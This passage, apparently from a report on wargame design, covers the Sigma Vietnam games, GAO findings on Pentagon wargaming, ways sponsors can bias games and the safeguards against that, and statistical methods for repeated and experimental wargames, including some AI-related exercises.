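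Ford, then a CIA officer, gives an eyewitness account of the game in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. He remembers that the American team included "true believers in victory through airpower". The team bombed the North heavily, but the North kept increasing its pressure on the South. The Americans could then either widen the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, helped critique the game on its last day and furiously charged that someone had rigged it.

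LeMay was one of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had sponsored the game, so the design evidently allowed a result that part of the sponsor hated. His complaint still deserves an answer, because American players chose North Vietnam's moves and umpires ruled on the results. Other people in those roles might have had the North give in. Two CIA officers who had played made almost the opposite complaint in a private memo to their director. They thought players had made "facile assumptions" about what bombing would achieve and had underestimated opposition to the war at home and abroad.

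Senior officials played a second game in September. The *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy* shows that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, agreed to take part. The umpires credited the American side with destroying every target on its original list, but the North still fought on. This makes it harder to argue that the umpires underestimated the damage bombing would do, though the officials playing North Vietnam could have misjudged how its leaders would respond to it.

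Schneider and Ganz (2024) write in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the final reports reached senior cabinet officials and that the results entered discussions at the National Security Council and the State Department. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, objected that the games put human emotions above rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond him to the president. This does not prove that McNamara kept them from the president, since Bundy or others could have mentioned them in an unrecorded conversation.

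Players also took different lessons from the games, which could support a case for either less bombing or heavier bombing. George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote to his superior in 1964 that a recent game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness" of air action against North Vietnam. Later events largely supported Ball, but he overstated what the game had shown, because its result depended on how American officials imagined the North would respond and on how the umpires ruled. John McCone, the CIA director, also lost confidence in the bombing plans, but Ford reports that he advised over the following months that any bombing should be sudden and on a large scale.

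Ford doubts that the April game affected planning. Who read the report may have mattered little. A State Department working group had already concluded in March that bombing would not work, and intelligence officers repeated similar warnings for another year. At a 2024 Hoover Institution panel, the historian Mark Moyar argued that Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought that losing South Vietnam would be far worse. A president who believed that could have read the Sigma reports in full and still decided to fight. Ford has an interest in showing that intelligence officers were right and ignored, but he quotes their warnings from documents written at the time.

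He also describes how review can weaken an unwelcome finding before it reaches a decision-maker. In early 1963, McCone sent back a gloomy draft estimate on South Vietnam with instructions to consult people "who really know the Vietnam scene". The people he named were responsible for carrying out the policy and were optimistic about it. The published version said that communist progress "has been blunted". Less than four weeks later, riots began in Hue, setting off the events that ended in the murder of South Vietnam's president. McCone later expressed regret. The document was an intelligence estimate, but a wargame report can go through the same kind of review.

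The games' apparent success at prediction has also distorted later accounts of them. A later press article, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, presents the game as a prediction that came true, and the Hoover Institution credits the series with predicting when marines would land at Da Nang. In the September game, however, the order sending marines to Da Nang was part of the opening scenario, so it was a good guess by the scenario's writers and did not come from players' decisions. At the Hoover panel, Schneider cautioned against judging games by whether they predicted the future correctly.

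### Secrecy, candour and checking

Because the Sigma games were classified, officers could argue against a policy their president was preparing without appearing to oppose him in public. Secrecy also meant that few people saw the results and outsiders could not examine LeMay's charge. Historians can now read the scenario, the messages between teams and the closing critique. The archive also holds the *SIGMA I-64 Presidential Library Box 30 Withdrawal Sheets*. Archivists use such sheets to list papers removed from a file, so the public record may still be incomplete.

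AI exercises with published reports tend to rely on non-attribution, a rule that nobody may reveal who said what. The journalist who wrote *How AI could make wars go nuclear* joined a Hoover Institution wargame on condition of not naming or quoting the other participants. RAND thanks the Robot Insurgency players without naming them. The rule makes it easier for players to speak candidly. Players in the RAND exercise said the government was poorly equipped to shut down infected machines, which a serving official might not have admitted if a reporter could quote them the next day.

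In small groups, job categories can reveal who said what. The first Robot Insurgency run had one current or former senior government principal and one current or former staff member. If the report had separated the principals' opinions from everyone else's, anyone who knew the guest list could have identified the speaker. RAND therefore has a good reason to write "participants" even where readers would like more detail.

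Because the players are anonymous, readers cannot tell whose interests a remark might serve. Some players suggested that the government might need partnerships with AI laboratories to analyse a rogue system. It would help to know whether the idea came from a Treasury official or from someone who hoped to work for a laboratory. Outsiders also cannot ask the players whether the report represents them fairly, and a player who thinks it does not may be unable to say so without breaking the anonymity rule.

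An organiser can protect participants' names and still publish the briefing, the options and the number of people who supported each point. Whether it does so depends on the publication rules it agrees with the sponsor.

Publicising a finding does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. Schneider and Ganz compare Sigma with recent think-tank games about a war over Taiwan. Newspapers and television have covered these games widely, and the White House could hardly have missed their warnings about dwindling munitions, yet by September 2024 the United States had not increased its stocks. Publicity may also change how participants play. A member of Congress may sound more resolute in a publicised game than in a closed one, knowing that voters and foreign governments will hear about it.

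## Safeguards in funding, authority and disclosure

An institution can limit a sponsor's influence by giving certain decisions to someone else or by making sure outsiders learn what the sponsor decided. The Pentagon has been slow to do either.

### What auditors found at the Pentagon

*Defense Analysis* (2023) is the most thorough outside check on the US Defense Department's wargames. It is an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, and it covers games meant to inform decisions, not those meant to teach. GAO found that no single office oversaw the department's wargames. Officials named ten guides to running a good game, and the auditors identified 13 principles that the guides share. But the Joint Staff had no regular system for grading the outside organisations that run games, and none of the five armed services had standard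 qualifications for wargamers.

Commands also differed in who ran their games. Strategic Command used its own staff for nearly all of them, while Indo-Pacific Command relied almost entirely on contractors and federally funded research centres. Either choice can introduce bias, because contractors want to please the sponsor and its own staff may want to spare it embarrassment. Officials at one command suspected that an aerospace contractor was using a game to promote systems it sold. GAO relied on interviews for such cases and did not choose a representative sample of interviewees, so its audit cannot show how common these cases are.

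GAO made ten recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. The table shows their status in GAO's latest update, mostly as of December 2025.

| What GAO recommended | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the use of inside and outside organisations to run games, then deal with any risks | 2 | Open |
| Share data from games, keep a master calendar and require organisations to report planned games | 3 | Open |
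| Consider standard training and qualifications in each service | 5 | Done for the Navy, Air Force and Space Force; open for the Army and Marine Corps |

All the completed work concerns training, which may help staff recognise a bad request sooner but does not give them the authority to refuse it. The recommendations most relevant to sponsors' influence are still open. The Pentagon had said that the National Defense University would assess the organisations that run its games and that fixes would begin in 2024, but by December 2025 the Pentagon had given GAO no update.

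### How to build a deceptive game

In October 2017 Downes-Martin chaired a working group of 17 experienced wargamers at a meeting of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional association. One team listed the features of well-intentioned games that had helped decision-makers. The other planned "malign" games, which look valid but lead a decision-maker into bad choices. The group reasoned that a list of good practices would not reveal every way to cheat. Its report, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, proposes 29 countermeasures. The table pairs some of them with the methods they address.

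| Way to deceive | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Choose a time span that does not suit the question | Document why the time, place and scope fit the objectives |
| Put advocates of a concept among the umpires | Have independent monitors watch the staff and players |
| Fill teams with people whose biases are known | Let the director move players who have a conflict of interest |
| Decide results with a simulation that nobody can inspect | Send the data to independent analysts |
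| Leave inconvenient play out of the report | Appoint an extra analyst to watch how staff handle the notes |
| Keep the decision-maker away until the final briefing | Put the decision-maker or a representative on the red team |

An honest designer in a hurry can make most of these mistakes, so finding one in a game does not prove bad intent. The working group thought some deception comes from people who are sure they are right and want to suppress anything that might contradict them. It drew the list from its members' experience and did not count cases. Several members worked for contractors such as Booz Allen Hamilton and Lockheed Martin or as independent consultants. They knew the business firsthand, but some might also be hired to do the extra reviewing they recommended.

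The group was mainly worried about games that deceive the sponsor, so the remedy in the last row of the table is to involve the decision-maker more. That would not help if the sponsor wanted a slanted result to show Congress or the public. Outside reviewers and monitors are useful in both situations, as long as they report to someone other than the people they are checking.

### Money the sponsor cannot withdraw

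Funding a wargame separately from its sponsor removes the threat that the organisation running it will lose its next contract. The Pentagon partly does this through its Wargaming Incentive Fund, which the Joint Staff manages. According to GAO, the fund receives $10 million a year, usually awards $200,000 to $500,000 at a time and grants about half of requests. This makes the organisation running a game less dependent on the budget of the office that asked for it. But the money goes to subjects that senior leaders care about, so control moves to more senior officials within the department. The fund is also small, receiving about $50 million in the five years GAO studied, while the department spent at least $279 million on wargames.

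Excess demand also gives wargame providers some protection. Officials at the Naval War College said they could meet only about 40% of the demand for their games, so they can turn away a sponsor who wants a predetermined result and still have plenty of work. Federally funded research centres can refuse work if the sponsor compromises their objectivity. A small firm with one large client might go out of business if it did the same.

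RAND funded its AI exercise Robot Insurgency from gifts and its own income, so no client could cancel it because of its findings. But donors who fund work this way give up any assurance that RAND will study the question they care about most. Independent funding also doesn't remove the influence of the organiser's own opinions, and there is no client to challenge them. Gifts run out, and an organiser who hopes for another may avoid disappointing the donor without being asked to.

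### A director who can refuse changes

Downes-Martin's interview with the sponsor produces a short paper on objectives. Student teams at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, which run 5 to 15 games a year for outside sponsors, go further and sign an agreement with their sponsor by the fourth week of an 11-week course. Jeff Appleget and Robert Burks, who teach the course, print a sample agreement in *Forging Wargamers*, edited by Bae (2022). The sample lists the objective, the issues to examine, who supplies the scenario and players, and the game's constraints, limitations and assumptions. If the sponsor later adds a task, the team can point to the agreement and ask to drop another.

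This agreement helps to stop a project from growing, but it would not stop a sponsor from steering the result. In the sample agreement, the sponsor supplies both the scenario and the players, and no clause covers changes to the rules during play. Appleget and Burks avoid calling the document a contract because sponsors would then want their lawyers to review it. A stronger agreement would probably take longer to negotiate.

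Two more clauses would close much of the gap. One would let the director refuse any change after signing. The other would require the director to record every change a superior imposed anyway, with the reason and the conclusions the game could no longer support. The 2017 working group recommends parts of this, saying that the report should describe the effect on the game if commanders impose inexperienced players, and that an outside archive should keep a log of changes to the data. In War on the Rocks, Bartels adds that designers should usually explain the changes to players as well, so that players do not lose faith in the game. A log would not have stopped the controllers of Millennium Challenge 2002 from restoring the fleet, but it would have recorded their decision alongside the result.

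A written record of the changes a sponsor requests matters more than the director's power to refuse them. Directors can be wrong, and a sponsor may have spotted a real error, such as a missile given twice its true range. If both sides have to write down their reasons, readers can judge who was right. In AI exercises, the director may also have founded the organisation or written its forecast. Nobody is likely to overrule such a director, so a right of refusal adds little, but a log is still useful and takes almost no effort to keep. The Robot Insurgency team could have published one for the changes it made between runs.

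### Umpires and a red team who do not answer to the sponsor

Staff at the Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told GAO that they work outside their sponsors' chain of command and can resist pressure. Contractors described a "firewall" between their wargaming services and their acquisition offices. This is a weaker safeguard because, although it can stop a salesperson from editing a scenario, both groups still work for a company that profits when the client is happy.

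The 2017 group would keep the sponsor and anyone else with a large stake off the blue team and away from adjudication. It would let them join the red team, where wanting to win gives them a reason to look for faults in their own plan. Downes-Martin noted that the highest-ranking officer had played red in some influential past games. However, a sponsor could attack half-heartedly, and junior teammates might not dare to object. The arrangement is safer if someone other than the sponsor leads the red team.

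Independent umpires may know less than the people they replace. One official told GAO that a research centre could not judge players' moves properly because it did not understand certain underwater capabilities. Good adversary players are also scarce and in demand for many games. In AI, people who know the most advanced systems well often work for the companies that build them. An organiser can ask such a person to explain what a system could do and let someone with no stake decide what happens. The designers of Intelligence Rising did both jobs themselves, which was cheap and practical but left nobody to question their rulings.

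Umpires can also depend on a company's software. Officials at several defence organisations preferred government-developed programs because they could see how the software reached its results, and they advised sponsors to be cautious with proprietary systems. The same caution makes sense when an AI company's own model helps decide how well AI performs in a game.

### Outside review before play

*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* recommends an independent review board that can reject assumptions as well as comment on them. The board would examine the objectives, scenario and data before play, and the adjudication and analysis afterward. The early review is the most valuable part. If a reviewer questions the assumed speed of AI progress before the first run, the designers can change it or prepare a second version, whereas after the last run they can only add a warning to the report.

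Anticipating complaints that such measures were onerous, slow and expensive, the working group said the time and money spent checking a game should depend on how much the game matters to national security. A two-hour class exercise does not need a board, but a game that a government will use to justify a treaty or a large purchase probably does. For something in between, an organiser could pay two outsiders with opposing views to spend an afternoon reviewing the briefing materials.

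Review works only if reviewers are willing to disagree. The small circle of AI forecasters who advise one another's projects could approve a mistake they all share. Someone who expects slow progress would question more of the opening of the AI Futures Project's exercise than someone who accepts its timetable. RAND had the Robot Insurgency report reviewed, but both reviewers were its own staff, and a review of the report comes too late to change the scenario.

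### The right to publish

In most Pentagon games, the sponsor receives the report and uses the results as it chooses. The agreement in Bae's book likewise gives the sponsor the report and all the game materials, and it includes no terms on publication. If a sponsor under those terms quotes only the favourable half of a finding, the organiser may have no way to correct the record.

The Marine Corps announced a different policy in 2022, while it was using wargames to support a ten-year redesign of its forces. It planned to publish unclassified versions of its main wargame reports within 90 days of each event. A fixed deadline is valuable because it applies whether or not the results are welcome. But the Corps would still decide what to remove as classified, so it could also remove passages that were merely embarrassing.

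A contract can give the organiser a right to publish, but an organiser who wants more work from the sponsor may never use it. A duty to publish by a certain date is stronger, especially if the sponsor can remove only secrets and personal details and the report marks each removal. Some sponsors would refuse those terms or take their games elsewhere. Organisers who commission their own AI exercises already have the right to publish. Their duty should cover every run in a series, so that readers also learn about the uneventful ones.

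### Three disclosure statements compared

CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* says that it is not always clear who funds a wargame, inside or outside government, and that this casts doubt on its findings. Bartels complains that too many reports give the findings without explaining the design.

The Pentagon has trouble tracking its own games. It set up a central repository for them in 2015, but most organisations can choose whether to contribute. Some service officials had never heard of it, and others thought it had closed. Sponsors who take money from the Wargaming Incentive Fund have to upload information about their games. Charities that fund AI exercises could require the same of their grantees. This would cost little and would not give the charities any say over the findings.

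The table compares disclosures by RAND and Intelligence Rising's designers with GAO's account of a May 2022 Naval War College game on supplying forces under attack.

| | Robot Insurgency | Intelligence Rising | Navy logistics game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | RAND's income and gifts, with donors named | A grantmaker, a named donor and paying clients | A named sponsor, but no cost |
| Conflicts of interest | RAND says that donors have no influence over findings | The designers acknowledge that they could steer the story | College staff say that they are outside their sponsors' chain of command |
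| Players | Job categories for each run | General backgrounds, types of client and locations | More than 200 people from over 40 organisations |
| What would help a reader most | The options shown to players and the changes between runs | Separate results for paid and unpaid games | The rules and the full report |

The Intelligence Rising statement is the most useful for finding bias, because it directs readers to the facilitators' rulings. Readers have to take RAND's statement about donors on trust, but they can use its table of players to check who took part. They would learn much more from an exercise that disclosed both.

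The Navy example shows why disclosure needs to cover more than the sponsor's name. The sponsor was the deputy chief of naval operations responsible for logistics, and the main findings were about which logistics investments would help most in a Pacific war. A logistics office has good reason to study that question. The Navy also found that many of the best investments were relatively cheap, which is not the obvious answer for an office that wants a bigger budget. Even so, readers would need the game's rules to see whether players could have spent the money on something other than logistics.

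If a scenario is released, future players might read it before they play. An organiser can avoid this by waiting until the series ends to release it, and can give the material to reviewers in the meantime.

### What a statement about donors leaves out

RAND states that donors do not influence its findings, but this statement does not cover how those donors chose whom to fund, which can affect which exercises get built. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Shahar Avin's unnamed project became Intelligence Rising after he received a seed grant and began working with people at other institutions.

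RAND could not fill this gap by writing a longer statement, because an organiser usually does not know which other teams applied for the same money or why they were turned down. The funder does know, and could publish the number and subjects of the proposals it rejected without naming the applicants. Funders could also pay for a second team that expects a different answer. This would cost more, but it would produce a competing exercise as well as a disclosure.

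The word "findings" is also narrow, because donors could stay out of the findings and still propose the question, comment on the scenario or recommend players. Nothing in RAND's account of Robot Insurgency indicates that they did. If they did not, RAND would lose nothing by extending its statement to cover the whole exercise.

### Independence and usefulness

A sponsor kept at a distance may ignore the result. Sepinsky, the lead wargame designer at CNA, writes in *Is It a Wargame?* (2021) that some of the most rigorous games he took part in struggled to have any lasting effect on their sponsors. He says many of the games he put together quickly did better because they made sponsors think hard about their plans. He attributes the difference to whether the sponsor knows how wargaming fits its priorities and follows up afterwards. He judges a game only by whether players or sponsors leave better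 equipped for their work.

His experience is a good reason to involve sponsors, but his test is too easy to pass, because an official who leaves with more confidence in a bad plan will also feel better equipped. Roger Meade of Booz Allen Hamilton, a member of the 2017 group, calls the problem a delicate balancing act. He thinks it is vital to win the sponsor's support without pandering or letting the sponsor's biases shape the game.

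Practitioners usually recommend involving the sponsor closely in setting the objectives but keeping it from influencing the outcome. Bartels wants designers to work as closely as possible with sponsors on what they hope to learn, and wants sponsors to accept that their side will sometimes lose. The 2017 group also invites the sponsor to a playtest, a trial run that exposes faults in the design. The group lists excluding the decision-maker entirely from the design as one way to deceive, because a sponsor who has never seen the assumptions cannot object to them.

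This arrangement is weakest at the playtest, because a sponsor who watches a trial run learns how the game is likely to end and can ask for changes before the official record begins. The log of changes should therefore start with the playtest. The group also suggests following the real game with a separate, shorter one for senior decision-makers, based on the events of the first. This lets them experience making the decisions without affecting the original result.

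Independence and usefulness conflict less when philanthropists fund an AI exercise. The donors do not have to act on the findings, so keeping them out of the design does little harm to the exercise's usefulness. An organiser can consult the government officials who do have to act about objectives, or invite them to play, without taking their money. The conflict is sharper when the same organisation funds the exercise and acts on its findings, as the US Army did with its exercise on AI and cyber defence. The Army's cyber commanders need to set the problem and question the players, but someone outside their command could choose the players and write the report.

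## Testing a finding with repeated and varied runs

Even an exercise with independent funding, a strong director and full disclosure can produce a conclusion that depends on one scenario or one set of participants. To find out whether the conclusion comes from the problem being studied or from the exercise itself, organisers have to run the exercise again. They can repeat it unchanged with new groups to see how much of the result was due to chance, then change one part to see how much that part mattered.

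### What agreement between four runs is worth

In Robot Insurgency, all four groups wanted to know quickly who was behind the attack. Let p be the share of all comparable groups that would want the same. If the groups are independent, the chance that all four would want this is p⁴. When p is 0.4, that chance is 0.0256, or about 1 in 39. A 95% interval conventionally excludes values of p that would produce a result this extreme less than 2.5% of the time, so it runs from about 40% to 100%. Four unanimous runs make it unlikely that only a few groups would want this, but it is still possible that most would not. The lower end of the interval rises to 54% with six unanimous runs, 69% with ten and 83% with twenty.

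This interval covers only chance differences in which groups played. If the scenario hides the attacker's identity, a hundred groups may all ask who it was. The interval will then be very narrow, but it provides no evidence about crises in which the attacker is known. The same problem arises when a facilitator steers every discussion the same way.

Counting players instead of groups makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because people in one room persuade one another. Survey statisticians correct for this with the formula:

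effective number of opinions = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of players, m is the size of each group, and ρ measures how similar opinions are within a group, from 0 (no more similar than strangers' opinions) to 1 (identical). Robot Insurgency had 50 players in groups averaging 12.5. If ρ were 0.3, which is a guess, the 50 players would count as about 11 independent opinions. If everyone in each group ended up agreeing, they would count as four.

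### How many runs a comparison needs

Comparing two versions of an exercise takes many more runs than most organisers can afford. Suppose 50% of groups recommend some measure in one version, and an organiser wants to detect a higher rate in the other. The number of runs needed in each version is roughly:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average. Using 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the organiser an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

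| Rate in the other version | Runs needed in each version |
|---|---|
| 60% | 388 |
| 70% | 93 |
| 80% | 39 |
| 95% | 15 |

RAND's 52 runs were spread over nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each. Telling an 80% rate from a 50% rate would take a total of 78 runs, even with only two versions to compare. With about 13 players per run, that means roughly 1,000 people if nobody plays twice.

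Girven writes that RAND eventually intends to combine insights from its scenarios. That is a sensible use of a varied series, because a need that comes up in a cyberattack, a pandemic and an economic crisis depends less on any one scenario. It could still depend on the format that all the scenarios share.

### Varying the scenario and the players separately

An organiser who wants to measure a sponsor's influence has to vary the things the sponsor chose. Suppose a sponsor supplies both the scenario and the guest list, and nearly every group recommends giving the government the power to shut down AI data centres. An outside team could write another scenario on the same question and draw players at random from everyone who holds a relevant post. Pairing each scenario with each set of players gives four versions of the exercise. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of groups that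 recommend the shutdown power after 40 runs of each version.

| | Sponsor's players | Independently drawn players |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's scenario | 90% | 70% |
| Independent scenario | 50% | 40% |

Reading down the columns shows that the sponsor's scenario adds 40 percentage points among the sponsor's players and 30 among the others, an average of 35. Reading across the rows shows that the sponsor's guest list adds 20 points in the sponsor's scenario and 10 in the independent one, an average of 15.

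The interaction is the difference between the two scenario effects:

(90 − 50) − (70 − 40) = 10 percentage points

The sponsor's scenario raises support for the shutdown power by ten points more among the sponsor's own players than among other people, perhaps because its players arrive ready to believe the scenario. Without the sponsor's scenario or players, 40% of groups still want the power, so the sponsor did not create the idea. But its choice of scenario and players raised support from a minority of groups to nearly all of them.

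An organiser who ran only the top-left and bottom-right versions would see a 50-point gap but couldn't tell how much of it came from the scenario and how much from the players. Comparing RAND's security games with its economic games has this weakness, because the scenario and the players both changed. The AI Futures Project's Plan A and Optimal China variants had the same weakness, and each was run only once.

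Even 160 runs leave much of this table uncertain. The standard error of the interaction is:

√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 40) ≈ 0.14

The interaction has a standard error of 14 points, and the two average effects each have a standard error of 7. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the scenario effect of 35 points is clear, the player effect of 15 is barely distinguishable from zero, and the interaction of 10 could easily be due to chance. Detecting an interaction that small with 80% power would take about 620 runs of each version, which no one will do with officials. Language models are poor substitutes for people, but they could play that many games, and the results could help identify which factors are worth testing on people.

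If the scenario has a large effect, anyone who relies on the finding needs a reason to believe the sponsor's scenario. The effect does not show that this scenario is wrong, because it may be the more realistic of the two. If all four versions had come out near 90%, neither the scenario nor the guest list would explain the result, and critics would have to look at something the versions shared, such as the facilitator or the list of options.

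### Seven games about a lost aircraft

Researchers have begun to run wargames as experiments, changing one factor and holding the rest constant. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether military planners respond less aggressively to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read an otherwise identical account in which it was a crewed plane and all four people aboard died.

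All three teams with a crewed plane recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. Lin-Greenberg counts each game as a single observation, since the members of a team decide together, and he accepts that seven games are too few for the usual statistical inference. But a handful of games can still be informative when an effect is this large. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that exactly those three drew the crewed plane would be 1 in 35, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams from seven.

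The discussions also help explain the result. A player on a drone team joked about sending Katunia a bill, while an Army colonel on a crewed-aircraft team said "The gloves are off." Drone teams worried about looking weak more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, but they thought diplomacy or a show of force would be enough.

The games changed two things at once, because losing the crewed plane also meant four deaths. Lin-Greenberg separated them in a survey of 158 American officers, some of whom read that the pilot had been rescued or captured. Those officers still chose a harsher response, on average, than officers who read about a drone. Because the survey and the games have different weaknesses, their agreement supports the finding better than more games of the same kind would have.

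Lin-Greenberg left out an opposing team so that no umpire's opinion could affect the result, and he notes that this made the games less realistic. In another wargame, he found that leaders who expect a mild response may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. Drones could therefore make incidents more common but each one less dangerous, and a game that stops after one side's reply can't show which effect is larger.

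### A two-by-two design with 115 teams

The International Crisis Wargame used a two-by-two design. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) report in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* that 580 players took part in 115 teams, at places that included American universities, a nuclear weapons laboratory, Norway and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which faced an equally strong nuclear rival over a disputed region. The designers randomly assigned each team a cyber exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a way to break into the rival's nuclear command system and stop it from launching. A team with a vulnerability was told that the rival had such an exploit against it. Teams then chose from 16 listed actions in a mild crisis and again in a severe one.

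No team used nuclear weapons in the mild crisis. In the severe crisis 9% did, divided as follows.

| | Has an exploit | Has no exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 11% | 0% |
| Not vulnerable | 21% | 0% |

The 9% amounts to nine or ten teams, all of which had an exploit. If exploits made no difference and about half of the teams had one, the chance that all nine or ten would have one is less than 1 in 500. It is much less certain that the exploit helped secure teams more than vulnerable ones. It added 21 points for secure teams and 11 for vulnerable ones, but each version had fewer than 30 teams on average, so the standard error of that ten-point gap is about ten points.

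In the mild crisis, most of the players who were vulnerable and had no exploit said this made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Many scholars had expected vulnerability to be the danger, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons might fire first. However, some vulnerable teams handed launch authority to junior commanders or to an automatic system, which worried the researchers.

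Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggressive behaviour to overconfidence, noting that in the severe crisis, over 30% of the teams without an exploit still wrote one into their plans. But the briefing told teams that their exploit had "a high probability of success", so some of their confidence came from the designers. The designers deliberately made the exploit unrealistically strong so that, if it changed nothing, they could conclude that weaker ones would not matter either. It did change behaviour, so the result holds for an exploit stronger than any a government is likely to have.

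A sponsor's choice of players is unlikely to explain a difference between teams drawn at random from those players. It could still affect the size of the difference, and the researchers suggest that future work compare players by nationality and expertise.

### The same question in a game and a survey

SIGNAL is an online game in which three players compete for resources and territory over five rounds. Fixed rules settle every action, so there is no umpire. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used it to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a small blast or mainly disable electronics. Some strategists think such weapons make nuclear war more likely because leaders would find them easier to use. Two of the players had only large nuclear weapons in 209 games, and had tailored ones as well in another 216.

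The odds of nuclear use were 2% higher with the tailored weapons, a difference well within chance. The 95% interval runs from about a third lower to 57% higher, so the games do not show that the weapons are harmless. Players may have fired in the last round because nobody could retaliate. Without that round, the odds were 24% higher, which is still within chance.

Reddie and Goldblum then asked survey respondents the same question, using written scenarios modelled on the game. Among the 208 people in the comparable groups, the share recommending nuclear use at some point rose from about 33% to 64% when tailored weapons were available. The survey's estimate differs from the game's by about three and a half standard errors, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance, so the change of method affected the result.

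The list of options may be part of the explanation. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear actions to choose from. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A sponsor could have used a competent study to support either view of the weapons, by commissioning only the survey to show that they were dangerous or only the game to show the opposite.

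How often players use nuclear weapons at all depends even more on the exercise. Reddie and Goldblum's model implies that players used them in about 73% of SIGNAL games, with or without tailored weapons, compared with 9% of the severe crises in the International Crisis Wargame. In SIGNAL, a large nuclear weapon removed six hexagons from a map, and each player decided alone. In the crisis game, players had to persuade a cabinet, and one who pushed for nuclear use reported being "overruled and impeached". Neither percentage estimates what real governments would do. A difference between two versions of one exercise is more trustworthy than either version's overall rate, although the SIGNAL difference did not hold under a different method.

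The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, and the Carnegie Corporation, a philanthropic foundation, helped pay for the SIGNAL study. Reddie and Goldblum call their combined results "suggestive of the destabilizing consequences" of tailored weapons. That claim is stronger than the game can support, but if anything the exaggeration runs against the interests of the nuclear agency, which makes such weapons.

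CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes one such experiment on AI, a set of crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The designers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival power had built AI into its national security system, and saw no observable effect on strategy. The result gives reason to question exercises that assume a rival's AI will dominate every decision, but AI was much weaker in 2023, and players might respond differently today. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments, funders and think tanks to pay for more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear risk.

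### What control leaves out

Many wargamers doubt that wargames should try to measure anything. Compton and colleagues write that wargames produce qualitative insights, and that asking them for statistical results is like criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. They are arguing against the use of AI and computer models in games, but the argument applies equally to experiments.

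Experimental games also leave little room for surprises that force people to adapt. The drone games and the International Crisis Wargame had no live opponent, and both used invented countries. The list of 16 actions made the crisis teams easy to compare, but such a list would probably have left out a move like Van Riper's surprise attack in Millennium Challenge. That attack mattered because nobody had planned for it. An organiser who wants to discover such moves should let people play freely against a capable red team.

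The researchers limited the harm from some of these sacrifices. Schneider and colleagues found that many players thought beyond a single move, writing conditional plans for how they would respond to different actions by the rival. In an online version of the game, 97.5% of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of respondents to an identical survey. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that a wargame's setting resembles real decision-making more closely than other research methods do. Players who understand the scenario are responding to the situation the researchers meant to test, though they may not be behaving as they would in a war.

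Whether a game needs statistics depends on the claim its organisers make from it. One run is enough to support "One group thought of cutting the undersea cables." "Officials would generally cut the cables" is a claim about a rate, and if games cannot measure rates, no game can support it. Sponsors should not treat an exercise as exploration when critics ask about sample size and as evidence when they brief a minister. Exploratory and controlled games also work well in sequence. An exploratory game can produce a surprising idea, and a simpler, controlled one can then test how many groups would adopt it and under what conditions.

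### Writing down the test in advance

An organiser can pick out a chance result from a single experiment as easily as from many reruns. A game with 16 possible actions and two crises has 32 outcomes to compare. If the factor under test had no effect on any of them, a 5% significance threshold would still produce 1.6 false alarms on average.

In one set of results from the SIGNAL study, Reddie and Goldblum estimated how six player characteristics, such as age and education, related to using nuclear weapons and to using them first. One of the 12 estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level. In that estimate, women were less likely to use nuclear weapons first. If none of the characteristics mattered and the estimates were independent, at least one would be significant by luck about 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). Readers can correct for this only because they reported all 12 estimates.

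Advance registration prevents this by putting the hypothesis and analysis plan in a dated public record before the first run. Lin-Greenberg's article includes something similar, a table of what he expected players to say and do in each version, and he reports where they surprised him. But readers cannot tell from a finished article when its author drew up such a table.

For an AI exercise, the record could state how many runs the organiser will hold, which options players will see, what counts as a group supporting a measure, and what result would count against the sponsor's position. The last entry is the hardest to write, but it shows whether the runs can test that position. If the sponsor of the data-centre exercise cannot name any result that would weaken the case for a shutdown power, there is little point in holding 40 runs.

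Analysts who register a plan can still report unexpected ideas if they label them as unplanned. Registration does not improve a bad question, because a sponsor can register a slanted scenario and follow the plan faithfully.

### Scenarios by people who disagree

An organiser can deal with a slanted scenario by asking an opponent to help write it. Psychologists call this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together and say beforehand what each expects. One advantage over outside review is that the opponent shares responsibility for the result, whereas a reviewer only comments on someone else's scenario.

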